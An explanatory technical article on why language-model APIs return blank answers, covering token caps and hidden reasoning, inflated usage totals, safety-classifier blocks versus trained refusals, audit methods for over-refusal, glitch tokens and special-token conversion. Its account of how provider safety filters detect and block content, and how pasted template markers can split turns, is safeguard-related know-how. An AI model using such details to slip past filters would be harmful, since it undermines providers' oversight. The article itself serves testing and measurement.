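Some developers claim that when a non-streamed response reaches the token cap, OpenAI's Chat Completions API discards any partial answer and counts its tokens as reasoning. If so, some responses that appear to contain only reasoning may have included part of an answer.

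In *GPT-5 on "minimal"*, a developer sent GPT-5 the same question at minimal effort with three different caps.

| Cap | Output tokens | Reported as reasoning | Text returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 400 | None |
| 600 | 600 | 600 | None |
| 700 | 508 | 0 | Full answer |

The last run suggests that GPT-5 could answer without any reasoning. If it had done so with a cap of 400 tokens, the caller should have received roughly the first 400 tokens of the answer. But the model may have reasoned in some runs and not in others, as another user suggested, and three runs are too few to tell. The prompt also encouraged reasoning by telling the model that its thinking time was not limited.

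More runs with caps just above the usual reasoning length could provide better evidence. If the API returns partial text, some answers should be cut off in the middle, as in the second row of the invented example above. If many runs return only blanks and full answers, that would support the developers' claim.

In a later report, *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a developer turned reasoning off and asked GPT-5.4 to explain relativity. The model returned normal text, with no reasoning tokens reported. When the developer capped completion tokens at 100, the response was blank, with 100 reasoning tokens reported. Another user reproduced the problem and found that the Responses API returned text with no reasoning under the same cap.

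The developer concluded that adding a cap turned the reasoning back on. A third user thought the model had written visible text and the API had withheld it. To test these explanations, a developer could keep reasoning off and set a cap high enough for the whole answer. The response should still contain reasoning tokens if the cap turns reasoning on, but should contain a full answer and report no reasoning tokens if the API only withholds partial text. The third user described the second result but posted no usage records in that thread.

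OpenAI recommended the Responses API as a workaround and said its engineers were looking into the problem. It did not say which explanation was right.

Partial text was also missing from an earlier Google response, quoted in *Proposed better handling of `MAX_TOKENS` finishReason*. The response, from Gemini 1.5 Flash, listed 15 candidate tokens but had no content. Hidden reasoning is unlikely to explain those tokens, because Google lists thinking as a feature of Gemini 2.5 and later.

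Lifan's response shows that o4-mini reached the cap. Given these reports, though, some of the 3,072 "reasoning" tokens could have been part of an answer if the API was withholding partial text at the time. A higher cap would help in either case.

### Token totals above the cap

In July 2026, developers reported that OpenAI's usage totals for GPT-5.6 were far too high. Ben_B, who had been running chess games between language models, described in *Gpt-5.6* (2026) a response with 466,818 output tokens whose visible answer was the move "d1d4". OpenAI listed only 21,064 of those tokens as reasoning, and the cap was 128,000 tokens.

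Another user, dogleg, then posted a blank response from a GPT-5.6 model with a cap of 16,384 tokens. The reasoning count was exactly 16,384 tokens, and the API correctly marked the response as incomplete, but the output total was 273,250 tokens. Ben_B had first thought the API was ignoring the cap, but withdrew that claim after seeing this response.

Ben_B and dogleg worked out a formula that fits the totals. GPT-5.6 returns its reasoning in several items, usually of about 512 tokens each. Let $V$ be the number of visible tokens, $R$ the number of reasoning tokens, $k$ the number of reasoning items, and $C_i$ the running total of reasoning tokens after item $i$. The correct output total would be $V + R$, but for completed responses the API appeared to report

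$$V + R + \sum_{i=1}^{k} C_i$$

This means the API adds the running total again after every item. One of dogleg's responses had 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven items and an answer of about four tokens. If the items are equal in size, the formula gives $4 + 3{,}624 + 3{,}624 \times 8/2 = 18{,}124$, exactly the figure the API reported. Blank responses seem to include only the sum of the running totals, which gives 270,336 for the response capped at 16,384, about 1% below the reported figure.

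The formula also fits another complaint, from August. In *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, a developer reported being charged $250 for 16 million output tokens on a single query, although the reasoning had stopped at the cap of 128,000. If the reasoning came in 250 items of 512 tokens each, the formula gives 16,064,000 tokens.

The model very probably did not generate all these tokens. Ben_B timed the calls and calculated that the worst one would have required about 2,000 tokens per second for almost four minutes. The reasoning counts imply a rate of 60 to 92 tokens per second for every call.

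Charges followed the total output count, even when it was higher than the reasoning count. A third user sent the same kind of request to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with a cap of 4,096 tokens, and both returned blank responses after 4,096 reasoning tokens. The output total was 4,096 tokens for GPT-5.5, which cost about 12 cents, and 18,586 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about 56 cents.

OpenAI asked for request IDs and timestamps, then passed the case to a specialised support team. It did not confirm a cause in the thread. The developers' formula makes an accounting fault likely, but they could not see OpenAI's code. In the August thread, users said support had closed their tickets without resolving the problem.

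The inflated totals can mislead a researcher trying to explain a blank response. In dogleg's blank response, the output total exceeds the reasoning count by 256,866 tokens, which looks like a long answer that the service lost. Comparing the reasoning count with the cap gives the right explanation. An output total above the cap is a sign that the total is wrong.

### Testing the explanation

The most direct way to test whether reasoning is using up the token cap is to raise the cap, leave everything else unchanged and send the request many times. The reasoning token counts provide more evidence than the return of text alone. If reasoning caused the blanks, and 40% of responses were blank with a cap of 3,072, about 40% of the new responses should use at least 3,072 reasoning tokens.

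| Result with a higher cap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Text returns, and the expected share of runs uses more reasoning than the old cap allowed | Reasoning used up the old cap |
| Text returns, but with little or no reasoning | The API may have withheld partial text |
| Responses are still blank, and the reasoning reaches the new cap | The reasoning may be stuck in a loop |
| Responses are still blank, but the reasoning stays well below the cap | Something else is responsible |

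The last row would include cases such as *Gemini 3 Pro Preview returns 0 text parts*, in which Gemini returned the finish reason `STOP` but no text. The cap test also helps with prompts that ask a model to embody a "void", because if a higher cap produces text, the model did not leave the response blank deliberately.

Lowering the reasoning effort is often cheaper, and Anthropic recommends it when the model has been thinking more than the task needs. It recommends raising the cap instead when answer quality matters. Lowering the effort is a weaker test because it changes how the model works on the problem, so the blanks might disappear for another reason. Raising the cap first is therefore better for measuring the model's usual behaviour. Some models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, don't allow reasoning to be turned off completely.

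Streaming can help test whether the API is withholding text, although it doesn't give the model more tokens. The developer can send the same request many times with and without streaming, using the same low cap. If partial answers arrive only with streaming, the API was probably dropping them from the non-streamed responses. If neither method returns partial text, hidden reasoning is the more likely explanation, though the API could be withholding text in both cases.

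## Was the answer blocked by a filter or refused by the model?

In commercial APIs, "refusal" can mean two things. Anthropic returns the stop reason `refusal` when a safety classifier stops a response, while OpenAI uses a `refusal` field for a decline the model wrote. A classifier block often leaves the answer empty. A refusal written by the model normally contains text, but a program that reads the wrong field can still record a blank.

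Confusing a filter block with a model refusal leads to wrong conclusions about the model. A block shows how the provider's filter treated a request. The model may have been writing a full answer when the filter stopped it, or it may never have received the prompt.

### How a safety classifier stops an answer

Most classifiers are machine-learning models too, but they sort text into categories instead of writing it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the system that runs alongside OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The system rates prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. Customers can choose which levels to block, except "safe", which always passes. Other classifiers give a yes-or-no result, such as whether an answer matches known song lyrics or source code.

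If a classifier blocks the answer and not the prompt, the model has already written some or all of the answer. With streaming, the caller may receive the opening before the block. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the caller receives only "Hello..". Without streaming, Azure normally returns no text from a blocked answer, though in rare cases it returns part of a long one.

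OpenAI also sometimes delays a streamed response to run additional checks when a user may be violating its policies. If a check fails, the request stops before the user receives any tokens.

Classifiers also block harmless requests, so a block is weak evidence that the prompt was harmful. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* says that the company's filters target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and sometimes flag legitimate work. dw-eastwind (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, reported a block on a routine product search in a system for selling industrial safety equipment. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice that a check is running does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

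### How models learn to refuse

Refusal training changes the answering model itself. Developers first train the model on examples of good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For years, this training mainly taught models to either comply with a safe request or refuse an unsafe one.

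OpenAI's o1 and o3 models learned to reason about the company's written policies before answering or refusing. In one example from OpenAI, o1 concludes in its hidden reasoning that a request is not allowed, then writes a one-sentence apology.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the weakness of this approach. The model's decision depended heavily on a prompt's apparent intent and less on what the answer would contain. For example, o3 fully answered one of two requests for the same information about igniting fireworks and flatly refused the other, which sounded more dangerous.

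For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed the goal from refusing bad requests to writing safe answers. During fine-tuning, the researchers give an existing reasoning model a prompt and the relevant safety policy, and tell it to consult the policy. They record the model's reasoning and answer, discard unsafe examples, and train the new model on the rest without the policy in the prompt. The new model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives.

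During reinforcement learning, two scoring models rate each final response from 0 to 1. One measures safety, $s$, and the other helpfulness, $h$. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The table shows how this works with invented scores for a dangerous request.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
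| Refusal with a reason and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A model can therefore earn a high reward on a dangerous request only by being helpful in some safe way.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in whether their safety training used the new method or refusal training. They generated four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. On malicious prompts, the new method made safe responses more than one point more helpful on a four-point scale and left overall safety about the same. Human reviewers compared responses to 2,000 of the prompts and found the new version more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained version in 30%.

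GPT-5 also gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones. That comparison is weaker evidence for the training method because the two models differ in many other ways. The controlled experiment found slightly lower safety on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think the additional failures were mostly less severe.

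While OpenAI was training its models to refuse less bluntly, both OpenAI and Anthropic were adding classifiers. OpenAI introduced new checks for hazardous information with GPT-5, and Anthropic's 2026 models have classifiers for subjects ranging from cyberattacks to the development of competing AI models. A blank answer to a sensitive prompt is therefore more likely to come from a separate filter than it was a few years ago.

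### Does refusal training produce blanks?

In principle, a model could learn to refuse by ending its turn immediately. An empty answer contains nothing harmful, so a poorly designed scoring system might count it as a correct refusal.

The available evidence suggests that models refuse in writing rather than by returning an empty completion. Anthropic lists model refusals as "standard text responses", separate from classifier blocks, and the refusals that Yuan and colleagues quote are also written sentences. If a model was fine-tuned on written refusals, it should be less likely to produce an end-of-turn token immediately, much as full responses in the training data made Alpaca and Guanaco less likely to return a blank.

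GPT-5's reward formula should further discourage blank responses. A blank would presumably score 1 for safety but close to 0 for helpfulness, so the reward would be close to 0. This is an inference from the formula. The older method offers less protection against blanks, because a scorer that checked only whether the model had refused might give a blank and an apology the same reward.

Direct evidence that refusal training produces blank completions would require comparing the same open-weight model before and after that training, with no filter in place. If the trained version ended its turn immediately much more often on harmful prompts, but not on similar harmless ones, the training would be the likely cause. Neither OpenAI's paper nor Anthropic's documentation reports such a comparison, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

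Safety training could still cause blanks indirectly. A model that reasons at length about a policy may reach a low output cap before it starts its answer. The blanks would then be most common on sensitive questions and would look like silent refusals, although the finish reason would show that the output had reached the cap.

### OpenAI's refusal field

A trained refusal can also leave the main text field, `content`, null even though the model wrote a reply. OpenAI explains why in its guide to Structured Outputs, a feature that makes the model's answer fit a format defined by the developer. If the format is a calendar event with a name, a date and a list of participants, a refusal doesn't fit, so the API returns it in a separate `refusal` field. A program that reads only `content` will miss it and may record an empty completion.

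The Responses API places a refusal inside the message as an item of type `refusal` and, when streaming, sends its text in separate events. A program that collects only ordinary text events can therefore end up with an empty string even though the model wrote a complete refusal.

OpenAI's documentation is somewhat unclear about what generates these refusals. The API reference describes the field's content as a message generated by the model, but a comment in the guide's sample code attributes the refusal to "the OpenAI safety system". Text in this field is good evidence that the API returned a refusal, but weaker evidence that the answering model alone decided to refuse.

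Some users have made the opposite mistake and seen a refusal where there was none. In *New "Refusal" response in prompt*, a developer reported that every response had become "refusal null" and suspected that OpenAI had tightened its safety settings. But null means there was no refusal. Another user in the thread, who had just switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o mini, realised that the newer model's responses contained an additional field.

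### How Anthropic reports a block

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives an example of a request that a classifier blocked before the model wrote anything. The response has HTTP status 200, an empty content list and the stop reason `refusal`. Its usage record lists 412 input tokens and no output tokens. The `stop_details` field gives the category of the block and a written explanation.

| Category | Reason for the block | Charge if nothing was written? |
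|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Possible help with cyberattacks, such as malware | No |
| `bio` | Possible help with biological harm | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Possible help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | A request to reproduce the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Another area of the usage policy | No |
| null | No named category | No |

Anthropic charges for some of these blanks to discourage large-scale attempts to defeat its safeguards. It chose the categories where it had measured few false positives as of September 2026. The usage record includes token counts whether or not Anthropic charges for them, so the counts don't show what the caller paid. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and the output already sent.

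Two of the categories have little to do with dangerous content. `frontier_llm` enforces a restriction in Anthropic's commercial terms, and ordinary machine-learning work can trigger it. `reasoning_extraction` could blank the answers to even a harmless history quiz because of the format the prompt requests. Evaluation prompts often ask a model to fill in a reasoning section before its answer or to include a "reasoning" field in JSON, and Anthropic lists both as common causes of this block. Anthropic provides summaries in separate thinking blocks for developers who need to see how the model reasoned.

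A null category is normal and doesn't mean that data is missing, so programs should identify a block by the stop reason instead. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, however, a blocked turn can have the stop reason `end_turn`, the same as a turn that ends immediately, so a program has to check `stop_details` as well.

Anthropic warns that if a conversation continues with a blocked turn still in it, later requests will also fail, and it tells developers to reset the conversation. In a multi-turn test, ten blanks in a row could therefore all result from one classifier decision. Counting them as ten independent refusals would exaggerate how often the classifier flags content.

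### How Google reports a block

Google reports blocked prompts and blocked answers in different places. If the prompt was blocked, `promptFeedback` gives a block reason. If the answer was blocked, the response normally contains a candidate whose finish reason gives the cause. The two lists of reasons overlap, as the following selection from Google Cloud shows.

| Value | Meaning | Blocked prompt | Blocked answer |
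|---|---|---|---|
| `SAFETY` | Potentially unsafe content | Yes | Yes |
| `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` | Content that Google prohibits | Yes | Yes |
| `BLOCKLIST` | A term on a list of blocked terms | Yes | Yes |
| `JAILBREAK` | An apparent attempt to defeat the safeguards | Yes | No |
| `RECITATION` | Possible copying from a source | No | Yes |
| `SPII` | Sensitive personal information | No | Yes |
| `OTHER` | Another reason | Yes | Yes |

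`OTHER` is the least informative value. Google lists the prompt's language as one possible reason for blocking a prompt with this value. A researcher who asks the same question in 20 languages and gets empty responses in two might suspect political censorship, when the service may just have rejected the language.

During streaming, Google sends the prompt feedback only in the first piece of the response. A program that saves only the last piece loses the block reason, and its record looks like an unexplained blank. For blocked answers, the safety ratings indicate which harm category caused the block, and `finishMessage` describes the stop in more detail.

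### OpenAI, Azure and Amazon Bedrock

OpenAI's Chat Completions API returns the finish reason `content_filter` when OpenAI's filters have removed text from an answer. In the Responses API, `content_filter` is one of the possible reasons for an `incomplete` response.

OpenAI often rejects a prompt with an error instead. In *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a GPT-5 user posted in August 2025 about an "Invalid prompt" error for a prompt that might violate the usage policy. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, requests to its most cyber-capable models can fail with the code `cyber_policy`. For organisations whose data OpenAI does not retain, this error can arrive mid-stream. A program that ignores error events would then save whatever text had arrived, possibly none, without recording why the response stopped.

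Azure returns an HTTP 400 error when its filter blocks the prompt, and status 200 with the finish reason `content_filter` and usually no text when it blocks the answer. Only the blocked answer counts as an empty completion, although the same filtering system produces both results.

If Azure's filter is down or takes too long, the service returns the answer unfiltered and adds an error message to the filter results. The same prompt could therefore produce an empty completion on one call and a full answer on the next, even if the model generated the same text both times.

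Yoshioka (2025) had turned off Azure's content filters but still received a written apology with the status `incomplete`. A moderator on Microsoft's forum attributed the apology to the model's own training. The wording fits that explanation, but the status is harder to explain because a trained refusal should normally end with a complete response.

Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies, can make a filter block look like a trained refusal. Customers can set up a filter called a guardrail and write the message that users see when it blocks something. In an example from AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a user asks for a heavy metal playlist and receives the customer's prewritten message, "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music." The usage record lists zero input and output tokens, and the stop reason is `guardrail_intervened`.

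The same stop reason appears when a guardrail only hides personal details, for example by replacing a name with a placeholder, and leaves the rest of the answer intact. To tell this apart from a block, a researcher needs the guardrail's trace, an optional record of its decisions. The trace contains the original names and addresses, so it needs the same protection as other sensitive data. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* also lists a separate Bedrock stop reason, `content_filtered`.

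The main signals are:

| Service | Blocked prompt | Blocked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Status 200, `refusal`, empty content | Status 200, `refusal`, sometimes with partial text |
| Google | No candidates, with a block reason | Candidate with a reason such as `SAFETY` |
| OpenAI | Often an error | `content_filter` |
| Azure | 400 error | Status 200, `content_filter`, usually no text |
| Amazon Bedrock guardrail | `guardrail_intervened` and the customer's message | `guardrail_intervened` and the customer's message |

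### Recitation and copyright blocks

Some filters detect copied text instead of dangerous content. Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, and a provider may want to avoid publishing copyrighted work. Google's finish reason `RECITATION` means the model stopped because its answer might repeat a source.

These filters can also stop answers based on a user's own material. Daniel, in *finishReason*, describes a legal assistant that summarises contracts, leases and court reports uploaded by its users. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly stopped partway through with `RECITATION`. In one case, the model generated 347 tokens from a 255,707-token prompt, but the response's content field was an empty object. According to Google's message, the answer might resemble existing copyrighted works.

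The empty object also lacked the usual field for the speaker's role, so Daniel's client library rejected the response as invalid and raised an error. A researcher using the same library might record a software failure and never see that a filter had blocked the answer.

The log in *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests* (2026) shows how persistent these blocks can be. A developer was using the model to label accounting entries, up to 500 per request. One request returned a blank with `RECITATION` three times in a row, and the developer's program then split its entries into two halves. The log shows no error for one half. The other half returned the same blank three times, as did each of the two smaller requests the program made from it, for a total of 12 blanks in the log.

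An output token count of zero does not prove that the model generated nothing. All 12 responses had a count of zero, but each took between about 17 and 65 seconds, long enough for the model to have written a good deal of text. `RECITATION` is also a reason for stopping an answer, not for rejecting a prompt. The filter therefore probably acted after the model had started, and the usage record probably left out the blocked text, whereas Daniel's record included it.

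Repeating a request is unlikely to help if the task leads to the same kind of answer each time. Here the model had to label a fixed list of entries, so its answers were probably very similar on every attempt.

Anthropic's API can return a 400 error when a request fails its copyright checks. An example from Microsoft shows that Azure's response format has separate fields for whether the filter detected protected text and whether it removed that text, so a match doesn't necessarily produce an empty completion.

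### When another model supplies the answer

Anthropic's fallback feature can replace an empty completion with an answer from a different model. A developer turns it on in the request, either by accepting Anthropic's recommended models or by naming up to three. If a classifier blocks the requested model, the API sends the request to the next model and returns its answer.

In Anthropic's example, a classifier blocks Claude Fable 5, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The final response lacks the two usual signs of a block because its stop reason is `end_turn` and `stop_details` is null. The block can still be detected because the `model` field names Opus 4.8, a special content block marks the change of model, and the usage record lists both attempts.

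Later turns may contain even less evidence. For about an hour after a fallback, the API can send the rest of the conversation directly to the model that answered. No classifier stopped those turns, so they contain no special block, and the substitution is visible only in the `model` field and the usage record.

If a classifier interrupts a streamed response, a second model continues from the text the first has already written, so a single answer can contain text from both models. Without streaming, the API discards the partial text and the second model starts from the beginning.

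Fallback doesn't remove every blank. Anthropic recommends no replacement model for some categories, including `reasoning_extraction`. If the replacement model is overloaded, the API returns the original block. The same prompts could therefore produce more blanks at busy times, even if neither the classifier nor the models had changed.

Fallback should normally be off in a study of a single model. Otherwise, the results for Fable 5 would include answers from Opus 4.8, mainly on the sensitive questions where a difference between the models might matter most. A study of what users receive from an application should keep the application's fallback setting and record which model answered.

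### What happens when an audit counts blanks as refusals

Audits of censorship or excessive caution usually send sensitive questions to several models and compare how often each one declines. An audit that counts every blank response as a refusal mixes model refusals with filter blocks, and perhaps also with responses that reached the token cap.

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 questions to each of two services. Each model writes 40 refusals, but a filter on service A also blocks 60 prompts before they reach the model.

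| Method | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Count blanks as refusals | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Leave blanks out | 40 of 940 (4.3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Report them separately | 4% refused, 6% blocked | 4% refused, 0% blocked |

The 10% figure is correct for a user who wants to know how often service A fails to answer, but it doesn't show that the model on service A is two and a half times as cautious. Leaving out the blanks can also mislead, because the filter has probably removed some of the questions that the model was most likely to refuse. The model's true refusal rate is between 4%, if it would have refused none of the 60 filtered questions, and 10%, if it would have refused all of them. The audit cannot narrow this range without data on those questions.

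When a filter removes an answer because of harmful content, the model has probably complied with the request, at least in part. Counting that blank as a trained refusal would make the model that most often writes prohibited material appear to be the most careful.

Comparisons between providers are especially fragile, because a simple script can classify the same event in different ways.

| What happens | What the script sees | Likely label |
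|---|---|---|
| Anthropic blocks a prompt | A successful response with no text | Refusal |
| Azure blocks a prompt | A 400 error | Failed call, left out |
| A Bedrock guardrail blocks a prompt | A polite apology | Refusal by the model |
| Anthropic's fallback model answers | Normal text | Answer from the requested model |
| OpenAI returns a refusal in its own field | Null in the main text field | Blank |

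An audit with these rules could find that a model is more restrictive on one cloud service than on another even if the services differ only in how they format a block. Similarly, the empty turns in *DistressBench* carried a content-filter flag, so they are poor evidence about how the models themselves respond to a person in crisis.

The change in OpenAI's training also affects audits that separate blanks correctly. A script that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss a partial answer that leaves out the important details. It would find fewer refusals in GPT-5 than in o3 even for questions where neither model gave the information. To compare the two, an audit needs at least four labels: full answer, partial answer, written refusal and filter block. Blanks with no block signal should stay in a separate group until the researcher has tested for other causes.

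## Can unusual tokens cause a blank answer?

Some tokens make language models misspell words, insult users or write about something unrelated. Researchers call these glitch tokens, and in principle one could also make a model end its turn immediately, returning a blank answer. In published tests, though, glitch tokens usually produce a wrong or strange answer, and the best evidence that one can cause a blank answer comes from a single token in GPT-4o.

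### Why some tokens are almost untrained

Developers build a tokenizer before they train the model, often from a smaller and different collection of text. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary is large enough. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data gets its own token even if the model's training data barely contains it.

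*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes an extreme case in StarCoder2, a family of open coding models, where several tokens came from a single document that repeated a very long variable name. Merging tokens into longer ones also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. For example, GPT-2 has a token for the username "TheNitromeFan" and another for "TheNitrome", which rarely occurs without the ending.

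A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training adjusts these numbers. If a token never appears in the training text, its input embedding stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero. When the token turns up in a prompt, the model has not learned what to do with it.

Land and Bartolo's counts support this explanation. They confirmed 200 under-trained tokens among 999 candidates in GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data. In GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same dataset for the tokenizer and the model, they confirmed only 10 of 993.

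### From SolidGoldMagikarp to automatic detection

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping tokens with similar embeddings when they noticed that the same odd strings kept appearing near the centres of the groups. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp". In *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, they later traced it to a Reddit user. When asked to repeat the string, ChatGPT answered "distribute".

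Rumbelow and Watkins (2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*) then used OpenAI's API at temperature 0 to ask a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The model repeated all but a few thousand. They gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problem tokens. They called about 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused", such as "bsite", which ChatGPT turned into "website".

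The unusual tokens led to evasions ("I can't hear you"), unrelated words, insults and strange spellings. ChatGPT also often stalled after writing an opening quotation mark, which was the closest symptom to a blank answer. Rumbelow and Watkins describe this as the norm for the tokens near the centre but give no count. The completion isn't empty, because a quotation mark is visible text, but a script that strips quotation marks before checking would record it as empty. By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT.

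Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, compared the odd tokens with ordinary strings. GPT-J repeated only 17 of 85 odd tokens, but all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings. In the GPT-3 tests, the same prompt often gave different answers at temperature 0, so a single call is a poor test of a suspect token.

Land and Bartolo replaced this search with a measurement of the model's weights. In most models they looked for input embeddings close to zero. Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and there they compared each token's embedding $e_i$ with $u$, the average embedding of tokens known to be unused:

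$$d_i = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot u}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

A small $d_i$ means that the token's embedding points in almost the same direction as those of the unused tokens. Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that should make a model repeat the token. They confirmed a token if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. In one model, OLMo v1.7, they also tested the rest of the vocabulary and found 191 such tokens in total, 175 of which were in the 2% shortlist.

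This method measures the probability of the correct token, so it doesn't show what the model would have written instead.

### How often is the symptom a blank?

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested seven models, including three from OpenAI through its API, on every token in their vocabularies. Each model had to repeat the token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks, and the tests found 7,895 of them. Three of the researchers then classified the failed answers by hand. The table shows the results for the repetition task.

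| Symptom | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 80.2% | 72.4% | 29.7% |
| Repeating or querying the question | 16.2% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Spelling mistake | 2.1% | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| Unrelated answer | 1.5% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| Saying it cannot do the task | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The categories add up to 100%, and all of them describe visible text, so the reported rate of blanks is zero. A few blanks could still have been counted in another category. The prompts ended with "Of course! Here is the repeated string:", and for the token "BundleOrNil", GPT-3.5 only repeated that phrase. In the spelling task, GPT-4 wrote that the string was empty when given one token made of punctuation and a line break, so it may have read the token as nothing but still wrote an answer.

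Glitch tokens also made answers longer. With no length limit, answers averaged about 199 tokens for glitch tokens and 59 for normal ones. The extra text could indirectly cause a blank answer if it were hidden reasoning that used up the output cap.

Glitch tokens are so common that finding one in a prompt is weak evidence that it caused a blank answer. Using GPT-4's tokenizer and its list of glitch tokens, Li and colleagues found that 1.3% of the tokens in Alpaca-52k, a popular training dataset, were glitch tokens. At that rate, a 100-token passage would contain about one on average, yet GPT-4 answers ordinary passages without trouble.

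The number of unusual tokens also depends heavily on how they are defined. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens in Llama 2 7B. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) asked the chat version to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens exactly, and the model failed on 6,425.

### What GlitchPatch shows about the cause

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) gives good evidence that the way text is split into tokens causes many of these failures. The team first tried to repair glitch tokens by deleting the merge rules that create them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this repaired 37% of the glitch tokens but broke almost 10% of the normal ones, because many normal tokens are built from the same pieces. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, removing "rastructure" also broke "Infrastructure".

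GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens without changing the tokenization rules. For each glitch token, it searches for a sequence of normal tokens that spells exactly the same text, tests the most promising candidates on the model and stores the one that performs best. When the glitch token later appears in a prompt, the system swaps in the stored sequence.

Across ten open-weight models, GlitchPatch repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens and reduced their average share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. It broke no normal tokens because it never replaces them. The best competing method, which changes the model itself, repaired 70.7%. The model receives the same text before and after a GlitchPatch repair, so only the change in tokenization can explain the improvement.

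Tang and colleagues used the same three kinds of task as Li and colleagues and scored each answer as a pass or a fail. A blank and a misspelling both count as failures, so the repair rate doesn't show how many blanks GlitchPatch would prevent. The definition of a glitch token is also broad, since between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the character-counting task.

### Evidence from commercial models

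Land and Bartolo also tested closed models through their APIs. They hid suspect tokens in a list of "passwords" in Python code and asked each model to reformat the list without changing its contents. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o invented different strings or repeated themselves. Claude 2.1 failed on some tokens, but none of the suspect tokens caused failures in the Claude 3 family, which probably uses a different tokenizer.

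Land and Bartolo found a character, 頃, that "appears to induce an 'end of text' token" in GPT-4o. If GPT-4o produced that token at the start of an answer, the caller would receive an empty completion. In the password test, GPT-4o would probably have written part of the list first, so the answer would have been cut short rather than empty. They report no rate or finish reason, so their result makes it plausible that a glitch token could cause a blank answer in a commercial API, but doesn't show how often this happens.

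There is less evidence from current models. Tang and colleagues say that the problem persists in Claude Opus 5 and cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), but the text in that post is just the words "see the below" and a dash. These are ordinary tokens, and they made Claude continue the user's message at length. The cause is probably a failure to track whose turn it is rather than a poorly trained token.

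*I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, describes tests of similar prompts in July 2026. The unfinished title "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" produced no visible text in 12 of 12 calls. Removing the number or replacing the cartographer with a blacksmith reduced this to 0 of 12. The stop reason was `refusal`, so a safety classifier had blocked the answers, even though the pattern looks like a glitch string.

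### Prompt text that resembles a special token

A prompt can contain the written form of a special token, for example when a user pastes part of a chat template and asks about it. The service can handle this text in several ways:

- It can treat the marker as ordinary characters and split it into several normal tokens. The model then sees the text as the user wrote it.
- It can strip the marker. If the prompt contained nothing else, the model receives an empty message.
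- It can convert the marker into the real special token. The model may then treat the message as finished and everything after it as a new turn or document.

Conversion could cause a blank answer if the pasted text contained both the start and the end of an assistant message, because the conversation would then seem to include a finished answer already. This is similar to when a caller sends Claude's completed response back unchanged.

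Land and Bartolo found cases of this conversion in open models. StarCoder2's tokenizer has no token for the hexadecimal byte F1 and substitutes the end-of-text token when a prompt contains it. No character currently defined in Unicode, the standard list of text characters, uses that byte, but it occurs on some web pages. Land and Bartolo documented the substitution but did not test its effect on answers.

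Special tokens can also appear in a model's output. When Land and Bartolo tested Mistral's large model through its API, it occasionally returned a tool-call marker or a numbered control token as visible text. A service that removes special tokens would have left these out, returning a blank answer if the output contained nothing else.

### Tokens that decode to nothing visible

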